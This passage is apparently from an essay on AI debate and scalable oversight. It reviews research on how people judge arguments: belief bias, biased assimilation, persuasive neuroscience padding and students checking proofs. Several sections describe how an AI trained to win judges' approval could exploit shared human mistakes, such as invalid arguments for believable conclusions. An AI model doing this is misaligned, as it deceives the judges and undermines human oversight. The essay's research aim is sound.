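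People were also more likely to reject their own argument if it was for a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues call this pattern selective laziness, meaning that people are careless about their own arguments but careful about those they think are someone else's. Their counts are enough to work out d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
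| Arguments for valid answers: accepted / rejected | 26 / 18 | 21 / 16 |
| Arguments for invalid answers: accepted / rejected | 22 / 42 | 15 / 34 |
| Share of valid rejected | 41% | 43% |
| Share of invalid rejected | 66% | 69% |
| Hit rate | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| d′ | 0.63 | 0.68 |

A d′ in this range is modest. A judge with this d′ who favored neither accepting nor rejecting, and who saw equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. People still did better here than while writing their arguments. At that stage of the second experiment, d′ was only about 0.2, if keeping an answer counts as accepting one's own argument for it.

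### Who judged which arguments

The comparison between writing and judging arguments gives judging an advantage. A participant who began to doubt her answer while justifying it had to find a better one among four others. After the switch, a participant who had been wrong saw the right answer labelled as her own. She may have kept it because she recognized it as right or because she thought she had chosen it.

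The switch also accounts for most of a second result. Trouche and colleagues report that the share of people with a valid answer to the switched puzzle rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. But everyone who had been wrong was now shown the right answer as their own. If all participants had kept the answer in the reminder, about 59% would have been right in the first experiment and 57% in the second.

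A general tendency to keep the attributed answer can't explain why people rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, since it would raise both rates equally. But the people who judged invalid arguments had all failed the puzzle, while those who judged valid ones had all solved it. The solvers may have accepted their own argument because they could still solve the puzzle. So the d′ of 0.6 to 0.7 combines judgments from two different groups and doesn't measure how well people who couldn't produce the answer tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

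For those people, the switched puzzle gives only a false-alarm rate (how often they accepted an invalid argument), which was roughly a third. Their hit rate (how often they accepted a valid one) would have to come from the four unswitched puzzles, where people who had answered wrongly saw arguments for the right answer. The article reports only that participants rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones on most of these puzzles. This also compares different groups, because only people who had solved a puzzle saw an invalid argument for it.

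Excluding people who noticed the switch also matters, because solvers noticed it more often than the others did (64% against 41% in the first experiment, and 61% against 30% in the second). *Discover* magazine's article *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggested that some of those who didn't notice may have paid little attention to the puzzles or to their own answers. The remaining solvers probably included a higher proportion of people who had guessed, or who had written a poor argument for a right answer. Trouche and colleagues sorted arguments by the answer and not by the quality of the reasoning, so some of the "valid" arguments may have deserved rejection, and people may discriminate better than the d′ suggests.

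### Changing one's mind after one argument

Earlier experiments measured more directly how often people who got a problem wrong accept a correct argument. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball puzzle and two others like it. After each answer, the student read a printed argument that an earlier participant had given aloud. The researchers chose arguments without phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess", so nothing showed how sure the speaker had been. Students who were wrong read an argument for the right answer in 40 cases, and switched to that answer in 18 of them (45%). Students who were right read an argument for a wrong answer in 35 cases, and none of them switched.

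The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

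Of the 185 people in the analysis, 19 had solved the puzzle, and none of them changed their minds when they read an argument for the usual wrong answer. Of the other 166 people, 65 (39%) changed to the right answer after reading a short argument for it. Nearly all of those 65 could then explain why it was right, so they had not just deferred to a stranger. In case this argument was unusually good, the researchers repeated the test with five arguments taken at random from people who had solved the puzzle. These convinced 41 of 83 people (49%), and the share convinced by each argument ranged from 33% to 63%.

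More than half of these people kept their wrong answer after reading a correct two-line argument. That is a poor result for an oversight method that depends on a judge accepting a surprising truth, although a debate would give the honest side more than one attempt to convince the judge.

It is harder to say how well such people reject bad arguments, because in the main experiments only solvers read arguments for wrong answers. Some evidence comes from a control experiment in which the researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at someone who is *also* married. In this version there is no way to tell, so the argument for "yes" fails, although it sounds much the same. The 26 people who answered this version correctly needed no insight to do so, and most would presumably have failed the original. Only one of them accepted the bad argument. In a matching control with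 the original question, 21 of 50 people who had been wrong accepted the good argument.

Together these give a hit rate of 0.42, a false-alarm rate of 0.04 and a d′ of about 1.6, much better than in the experiments with the switch. The d′ is rough, since one more acceptance among the 26 would lower it to about 1.2. The bad argument was also easy to reject, because it showed that a married person was looking at an unmarried one, which wasn't the question. An AI trained to persuade would presumably give a subtler argument.

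Being sure of a wrong answer did not stop people from changing it. In the main experiment with the Linda puzzle, 42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half changed their minds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who thought they had good reasons for the wrong answer were, if anything, more likely to give it up. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that the argument was simple enough to produce a sudden "aha" before people started thinking of counterarguments. If so, the finding may not extend to long arguments, which give people time to think of them.

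### Truth wins

People do better still when they can talk to one another. The classic example is the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. Many people pick E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

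Trouche, Sander and Mercier describe a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil in which 70 to 80% of participants solved this task after discussing it in small groups. Only 10 to 20% of people from the same population solved it alone. Later experiments have found smaller but still large gains, for instance from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which most people underestimated how much discussion helps, as did specialists.

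The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin and others call what happens in such groups "truth wins". If one member has understood the problem, the group adopts her answer, even if she alone defends it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this with Swiss students discussing the Linda puzzle and French ten-year-olds discussing three arithmetic problems. The last column counts only groups in which at least one member had the right answer before the discussion.

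| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups in which truth won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda puzzle (students) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 |
| Time for birds to circle a mountain (children) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Number of books on a shelf (children) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Profit from trading a stamp (children) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

In five of the student groups, a single member persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11 groups, no member with the right answer was the most confident in the group. The researchers left out another group that had a solver but did not give the expected answer, arguing that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers.

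Students who agreed with the correct argument did not always understand it. They then worked alone on two new puzzles, one built like the original and one where there was no way to tell. The second made the test more demanding, because students who had merely learned to answer "yes" would get it wrong. Of the 55 students whose group had reached the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. The other 24 had endorsed a correct argument but could not reuse it. Of the same 55, 19 had solved the original puzzle without help.

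There is some direct evidence that groups improve because members evaluate each other's arguments. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. But Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned just as much. They attribute this to feedback from the payoffs and to the pooling of information. So people can get better at such a task without weighing anyone's explicit argument.

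Confidence sometimes matters more than the experiments in the table suggest. Trouche, Sander and Mercier cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right, and in 7 of the 12 cases where it was wrong. Trouche, Sander and Mercier also cite a finding by Aramovich and Larson that the only person with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it. They reply that some of these people may have guessed from a list of options, in which case they had no argument to give.

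That reply is fair but hard to test without knowing what people said to each other. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few studies have observed groups directly, so it is unclear how often the members with the right answer demonstrate it.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

Laughlin never held that truth wins on every problem. In 1986, he and Ellis set out four conditions under which a group member can demonstrate an answer to the others:

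- The group agrees on a conceptual system in which the problem can be solved, such as arithmetic.
- There is enough information to solve it within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough about the system to recognize a correct solution when someone proposes one.
- The member who has the solution is able and motivated to demonstrate it, and has enough time.

Oversight needs human judges to meet something close to the third condition. Truth-wins experiments show what happens when that condition holds, but they can't show that it holds when a layperson judges a superhuman mathematician's argument. An AI might also break the first condition by reasoning with concepts that no human has learned yet. It would meet the fourth only if it were motivated to show people the truth, which people designing scalable oversight can't assume.

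Right answers have less of an advantage over wrong ones when they are harder to recognize. In one of Laughlin's experiments, the same groups of four took two tests. One was the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that links three others. Once someone suggests the right word, the others can usually see that it fits, and one member with the right answer was generally enough for the group to get it right. On the other test, which measured general mental ability, a lone member with the right answer faced strong pressure to conform.

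*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately on problems that required finding a hidden rule. The groups only matched the second-best of the four individuals at finding correct rules, but they matched the best at rejecting implausible ones. This makes sense, because one counterexample can refute a rule, while no number of examples can prove it. The result also fits the hope behind debate that people can recognize a flaw when someone points it out, though here the people pointing out flaws were ordinary group members with no training in persuasion.

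In Mercier's review, which covers a wider range of tasks, groups did up to about three times as well as individuals on problems with a demonstrable answer. The gains appeared among French and Japanese students and among adults in a traditional Maya community. In lie detection, forecasting, medical diagnosis and judicial decisions, groups did only up to about 1.3 times as well. Part of the difference is that people who are already right half the time can't become three times as accurate. But many of the questions people would want to ask an advanced AI look more like forecasting than like the bat-and-ball problem.

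The stamp problem in the table shows that groups do not always adopt a member's right answer, even in simple arithmetic. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because they count buying the stamp back at a higher price as a €10 loss. The children who got it right had good reasons for their answer, but 5 of the 13 groups that included one of them did not adopt it. A 1967 study by Johnson and Torcivia found the same thing with pairs of adults. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that someone can know how to get €20 without being able to explain what is wrong with the argument for €10. An honest debater would face the same difficulty whenever a wrong answer appeals to people for reasons that are hard to put into words.

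Correct answers fared worst when the people judging lacked the concepts they needed. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, schoolchildren discussed a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which they had presumably never learned, and gave more wrong answers afterward than before. Trouche, Sander and Mercier point out that the children who persuaded the others may have had the better arguments, since a wrong theory of physics can fit everything a thirteen-year-old knows. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that on problems about base rates (how common something is to begin with), arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. Experts had long disagreed about some of those problems.

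The children in Levin and Druyan's study had a skill gap, and discussing the problem made them do worse. By contrast, almost everyone who gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong can add 5 cents to $1.05, so they already know all the arithmetic in the argument for the right answer.

Nearly all these experiments also involved people with no strong reason to deceive each other. Mercier writes that discussion works only if the participants share some incentives, even if only that everyone benefits from accurate beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* likewise concludes that discussion seems to help when people have common incentives but disagree. Even ordinary workplaces can lack these shared incentives. In *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022), the business researcher Nate Meikle remarks that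 a group member may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer. An AI debater trained only to win is rewarded for winning whether or not the judge ends up with accurate beliefs.

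## Experiments on bias in judging other people's arguments

In most disputes that matter, people have an opinion about the conclusion before they hear the argument, unlike in the bat-and-ball problem, where few people care whether the ball costs 5 cents or 10. Arguments also differ in ways unrelated to their soundness, such as length and vocabulary. Psychologists have studied how prior opinions and these differences affect judges, and whether the effects are larger in people who know less or reason less well. If many judges make the same mistake in the same circumstances, an AI trained to persuade them can learn to cause that mistake.

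### Believable conclusions

Belief bias means accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, not because the reasoning holds. The standard demonstration comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They used syllogisms, which draw a conclusion about two categories from two premises. Each of 24 students read four short passages, written like articles on current affairs, with the premises somewhere in the text. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Each student judged one syllogism of each type. In slightly simplified wording, the types were:

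| Type | Example | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
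| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The invalid argument for a believable conclusion fails because if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, its premises could still be true but its conclusion would be false. Yet 22 of the 24 students accepted it, the same number that accepted the valid argument for a believable conclusion. Students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but 27% of the time when the two conflicted, which is worse than guessing.

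Evans and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64 students and then with another 32. Some of the 64 saw the premises without the surrounding passage, which made no difference. The 32 were told to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. In the two experiments, students still accepted 66% and 67% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 13% and 6% of those with unbelievable ones. So the bias doesn't seem to come from having to find the premises in a passage or from unclear instructions.

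In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers aloud. On the valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 25 who mentioned both premises accepted it, but only 5 of the other 23 did. On the invalid argument for a believable conclusion, 13 of the 17 who mentioned both premises wrongly accepted it, as did 19 of the other 31. Attending to the premises may therefore help people accept a valid argument for a conclusion they find unbelievable, without helping them reject an invalid argument for something they believe. But Evans and colleagues warn that some students may have been rationalizing answers they had reached in another way.

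One possible explanation for this bias is that people check an argument's logic only when they disagree with its conclusion. Another is that they check every argument but think it is good enough if the premises don't rule the conclusion out.

### Worse discrimination or a lower bar

In the first experiment, students accepted valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones. They accepted valid and invalid arguments for believable conclusions equally often. Most psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

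Differences between percentages can mislead, however. A hypothetical judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If she lowers her threshold for acceptance by one standard deviation, she accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. The gap shrinks to 24 points, although she distinguishes valid from invalid arguments as well as before.

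According to *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), Dube, Rotello and Heit raised this problem in 2010. They asked people to rate on a six-point scale how sure they were that each argument was valid or invalid. A researcher can then count only the surest "valid" ratings as acceptances, then add the next surest, and so on, to see how hit rates and false-alarm rates rise together as the standard for acceptance loosens. Dube and colleagues concluded that people accept arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, but that belief doesn't change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Klauer and Kellen disputed this in 2011, and Dube and colleagues replied the next year.

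Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 sets of such ratings from 993 people. They estimated discrimination, in effect d′, at 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the margin of error. So on average, Dube and colleagues seem to have been right that belief doesn't change discrimination. It is less clear whether people demand less of arguments for believable conclusions or find those arguments stronger, because both would look the same in this kind of analysis.

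In either case, people were poor at telling good arguments from bad ones, about as poor as when they judged their own arguments without recognizing them. Trippas and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 125 people compared abstract syllogisms side by side. When one syllogism was valid and the other invalid, people asked to pick the valid one were right 64% of the time, and people asked to pick the invalid one were right 60% of the time. A judge at the end of a debate makes a similar choice, but has also heard each side criticize the other.

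Stronger and weaker reasoners differ in a way the average doesn't show. In one of the 22 data sets, 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three trick questions in the style of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Trippas and colleagues called the 111 people who got at least one question right "analytic" and the other 71 "intuitive". The last row of the table, calculated from their model, shows how much a believable conclusion raised people's readiness to accept an argument, in the same units as d′.

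| | Analytic | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| d′, believable conclusions | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| d′, unbelievable conclusions | 1.38 | 0.49 |
| Effect of believability on acceptance | 0.64 | 1.04 |

An argument's validity mattered almost twice as much as the believability of its conclusion in the analytic group, while believability mattered twice as much as validity in the intuitive group. The analytic group also told valid arguments from invalid ones more accurately when they doubted the conclusion, but the intuitive group did not. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes a similar result from 2013, in which believability affected accuracy only under certain conditions, such as higher ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time. Doubting a conclusion seems to improve people's judgment only if they can check the argument. However, the test measures a habit of thought rather than knowledge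 of a subject.

Trippas and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier analysis of experiments in which people saw only the premises and had to draw their own conclusions. The valid forms that were hardest to judge were also among the hardest to draw conclusions from. But two of the invalid forms that people judged worst had been fairly easy for people who saw only the premises. Trippas and colleagues conclude that the two tasks probably don't use exactly the same mental processes, so a person may accept an invalid conclusion that she would not have drawn herself.

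### Disliked conclusions

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and criticize opposing evidence. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), who describe the experiment in detail, the researchers selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford students. Each of these 48 students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither finding was always paired with the better method.

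The students first saw each study's result, then its method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. They also made the stronger claim that reading mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. The students reported moving apart only after they had read the details. When they had seen just a study's result, both groups reported moving toward the position it supported. The criticisms and replies were supposed to help the students evaluate the studies, but may also have given them reasons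 to dismiss the one they disliked.

Replications have reproduced the biased ratings more consistently than the polarization. Guess and Coppock gave Lord and colleagues' mixed evidence to 118 people online in 2014. Supporters found the study on their side more convincing by 4.1 points and opponents by 2.2, compared with 3.2 and 2.2 in the original. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation in four studies. But in Lord and colleagues' design, everyone saw the same evidence and participants estimated their own attitude change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes directly before and after the experiment has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that genuine polarization occurs but infrequently. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different mixes of evidence, supporters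 and opponents both moved towards whatever evidence they received, so people can evidently call a study weak and still learn from it.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people read arguments they disagree with. They surveyed 112 students about their opinions and chose seven issues that split them about evenly, including whether the death penalty should be abolished. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated the strength of 14 arguments, one for each side of each issue. Each argument had a single premise, for example that some people sentenced to death may be innocent. A computer timed the reading, and the students then listed the thoughts that came to mind.

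Across two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, came up with more objections to them and judged them to be weaker. Edwards and Smith's explanation is that any argument brings some related beliefs to mind, but one that people disagree with also makes them deliberately search their memory for material to use against it. If the only cause were that people remember more facts for their own side, they should come up with about as many thoughts whichever side an argument supports.

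Because of the selective laziness described earlier, people are more careful with other people's arguments than with their own. These results fit Mercier's prediction that people are most careful when they disagree. Knowing more may not remove this bias. In Edwards and Smith's survey, students who felt strongly about an issue also tended to say they knew more about it, and someone who knows a lot has more objections to draw on.

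### When harder scrutiny is reasonable

Checking surprising claims more carefully can be rational. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and that studies like those in the experiment reach the right answer 80% of the time. If a study finds no deterrence, the probability that it is wrong is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

If it finds deterrence, the probability that it is wrong is only about 3%. She has good reason to check the first study for flaws before checking the second. Mercier and Sperber describe a similar process in ordinary conversation. When a trusted speaker contradicts what a listener believes, the listener has to revise either the belief or the trust, and will usually make whichever change restores coherence more easily.

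By the same calculation, her confidence should drop from 90% to 69% after she reads the study that found no deterrence. An equally good study that found deterrence should bring it back to 90%. So this defense can justify rating the two studies differently, but not becoming more extreme after reading both. It also doesn't excuse the errors on syllogisms, since the students had to assume that the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed.

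The defense also depends on how accurate the judge's initial opinions are. If she is 90% sure of something false, she will look hardest for flaws in the arguments that could correct her. This is more likely when an AI knows much more about the question than she does, because more of the true things it tells her will surprise her. She will also examine a flawed argument less closely if she already believes its conclusion.

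### Surface cues

A judge who can't assess an argument's content may judge it by its appearance instead. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* summarizes research finding that people tend to prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes or add an empty label for what they explain. Confidence can also sway people, as with the pairs mentioned earlier who adopted the more confident partner's answer even when it was wrong.

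Irrelevant technical detail is the cue researchers have studied most closely across levels of expertise. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people 18 findings from psychology, each with an explanation to rate from −3 to 3 (materials and results described in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*). One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble imagining what it is like not to know something. A bad one, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, just repeated the finding. Each explanation also came in a version with an added sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe, which explained nothing.

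Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 laypeople, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that laypeople and students gave to bad explanations, so taking the course had not protected the students. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

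Padding an explanation with neuroscience also makes it longer, which might explain the padding's appeal. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) and found that length and neuroscience independently raised ratings. In an experiment described in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared a good explanation with a bad one usually chose the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Putting two explanations side by side, as a debate does with arguments, therefore doesn't remove the problem if only the dishonest side uses the padding.

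Other researchers have mostly confirmed the effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. Their own online study collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people at six levels of expertise. Padding raised ratings among people with little expertise and lowered them among experts.

Their statistical model makes it possible to compare the effect of padding with the effect of a good explanation. On the model's scale (the log-odds of a higher rating), a good explanation was worth 0.70 more than a bad one. The effects of padding, calculated from the model's coefficients, are:

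| Expertise | People | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | +1.01 |
| High school diploma | 124 | +0.70 |
| University degree in another field | 112 | +0.39 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | +0.09 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.22 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | −0.53 |

People whose highest qualification was a high school diploma were swayed as much by a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience as by an actual explanation. The figures for each education level are rough, because they come from a model in which the effect changes by the same amount from one level to the next.

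The study did not show that experts were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on the seven-point scale, and this gap did not vary reliably with expertise. Some experts gave high marks to explanations that only repeated the finding. However, only 84 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in the field. Väth and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, in which experts' ratings averaged 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones. The two studies' results are more consistent on whether expertise protects people from padding than on whether it helps them recognize a good explanation.

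A single example can give a different result. Väth and colleagues also report 15 years of a classroom exercise at the University of Göttingen, in which 887 science students each rated one explanation of the same finding on a scale from −2 to 2. Much like the experts in 2008, the students rated the good explanation lower with neuroscience (0.28 on average) than without it (0.83). They rated the bad explanation about zero either way. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern stabilized only after about 400 students.

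The effect may not extend to other kinds of technical detail. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences that contained irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. But *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce this. In ten experiments with 1,971 people, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) found that adding a brain image had little or no influence on how credible people thought a claim was.

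Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, which admires the 2008 study, warns that the study's finding is itself appealing because it confirms what many readers already thought. Most of these experiments also asked how satisfying an explanation was. People may enjoy a padded explanation more without being more likely to accept a false one, so the ratings don't show how many wrong judgments padding would cause.

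### Random and shared errors

Developers can combine the verdicts of many judges, which removes some errors but makes others worse. Suppose 11 people vote independently on each type of syllogism, and each is right as often as the students in Evans and colleagues' third experiment:

| Type of argument | One judge is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 91% | over 99% |
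| Valid, unbelievable | 53% | 58% |
| Invalid, believable | 33% | 12% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 94% | over 99% |
| Average | 68% | 67% |

The vote almost eliminates occasional slips, such as accepting an invalid argument for an unbelievable conclusion. But most judges accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions, so the majority is wrong about these more often than a single judge. The two effects cancel out, so 11 judges do no better overall than one. Letting the judges talk to each other might help, as it did with the puzzles in the previous section, if at least one of them saw the flaw and could explain it.

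Even a systematic bias can average out if it pushes different people in opposite directions. In Lord and colleagues' experiment, each camp rated the study supporting its own side two or three points more convincing than the other study. Averaging the two camps' ratings leaves the studies only half a point apart. A panel of both laypeople and neuroscientists might cancel some of the effect of padding in the same way. But you can't balance a panel like this when almost everyone starts with the same wrong idea, such as that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents.

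An AI trained to win a panel's approval would benefit most from these shared mistakes. In the voting example, if the AI learned to make only invalid arguments for believable conclusions, a single judge would catch a third of them, but the panel of 11 would catch about an eighth.

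## Studies of students and mathematicians judging proofs

Researchers in mathematics education can ask a student to prove a theorem before showing her other people's attempts, so they can find out whether she could have produced a proof herself. Psychologists who study belief bias or padded explanations seldom check this. The mathematics researchers can also mark her verdicts fairly reliably, because mathematicians mostly agree on whether a short proof is valid. And because the theorems in these studies are true, she can't reject a bad proof just by noticing that its conclusion is wrong.

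### What the reader has to supply

A proof that spelled out every logical step would be too long to read, so mathematicians leave gaps for the reader to fill. Suppose a proof says that n × n = 3x, where n and x are whole numbers, and that 3 therefore divides n. This follows only because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. A reason like this, which connects a step to earlier ones and is often left unstated, is called a warrant. If the proof used 4 instead of 3, the step would have no valid warrant and would be wrong, because 2 × 2 is a multiple of 4 but 2 is not.

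In 2005, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock proposed an account of how readers deal with these gaps. As Inglis and Alcock describe it in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), the reader has to notice that a step needs a warrant, infer the warrant the author had in mind, and decide whether it is valid. Only the third task is evaluation in the ordinary sense. To infer a warrant, the reader has to produce a small piece of the argument that isn't on the page.

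Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, likewise conclude that checking a proof usually involves constructing parts of one. They still think writing a proof is harder, because more ideas have to come to mind at the right time. The writer also often has to work from both ends towards the middle, while a reader can mostly go from the first line to the last.

If this is right, a judge needs to be able to fill the gaps in a proof, which is harder when the gaps are bigger, but she doesn't need to be able to find the whole proof herself. A debate might make this easier. If the opponent points out a missing warrant and the first debater has to state it, the judge only has to decide whether it is valid.

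### Four arguments for one theorem

Selden and Selden interviewed eight students individually, about a month into an American university course on writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that if n is a positive whole number and n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. They were given a short list of facts about multiples of 3, and two of them succeeded. All eight then judged four arguments for the theorem that earlier students had handed in on a take-home test.

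One of the four, argument (b), is a proof. If n is not a multiple of 3, it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Their squares are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, which are both one more than a multiple of 3. So n² can't be a multiple of 3 unless n is.

Argument (d) looks just as tidy. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

1. Let n² be a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m, for some positive whole number m.
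3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, which shows that m is a multiple of 3.

The second line assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. The third line then shows that n² is a multiple of 3 if n is, which is true but is the converse of the theorem. (The m in the last line seems to be a slip.) If every 3 were replaced with a 4, the argument would look no worse, but it would "prove" that 2 is a multiple of 4 because 2² is.

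The students could change their minds as they went along, and until near the end they could say they were unsure.

| Argument | What is wrong with it | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Treats odd and even numbers separately for no good reason, makes mistakes in algebra, and doesn't justify its conclusion | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| (b) | Nothing | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| (c) | Goes from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" without giving a reason | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
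| (d) | Proves the converse | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The share of correct judgments rose from 46% to 81%. The first figure counts "unsure" as incorrect, so Selden and Selden are a little harsh in describing it as about what chance would give. When students gave a definite answer at the start, they were right 15 times out of 23, or 65%. But three of the four arguments were flawed, so a student who rejected all four would have scored 75%.

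The students did better than that comparison suggests. By the end, all eight accepted the real proof, and they accepted the flawed arguments in only 6 of 24 cases. This gives a d′ of a little over 2, after a standard adjustment for the perfect hit rate. The estimate is very rough because it comes from eight people and one real proof, but it is well above the 0.6 or 0.7 in the experiments on logic puzzles and syllogisms.

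The cause of the improvement is less clear. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, asked them to explain their thinking and answered general questions about how people write proofs, but never told them whether an argument was valid. One student first said that (d) was a proof, but after some questions about it, she thought silently for 30 seconds and said she no longer believed it. Selden and Selden attribute most of the improvement to such exchanges. But the students also read all the arguments twice, and there was no comparison group that reread them without being interviewed. The interviewer also knew which arguments were valid, and may have hinted at this by asking more questions about some than others.

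### Right verdicts without the right reason

Seven students ended up judging (d) correctly, but only the two who had proved the theorem themselves said that it proved the converse. This is the study's most direct evidence that people who can produce an argument see more in other people's, although it comes from only two students. Naming the converse may also be too strict a test, since the student with the pencil eventually noticed the actual mistake, which was that the argument started from n = 3m instead of n² = 3m.

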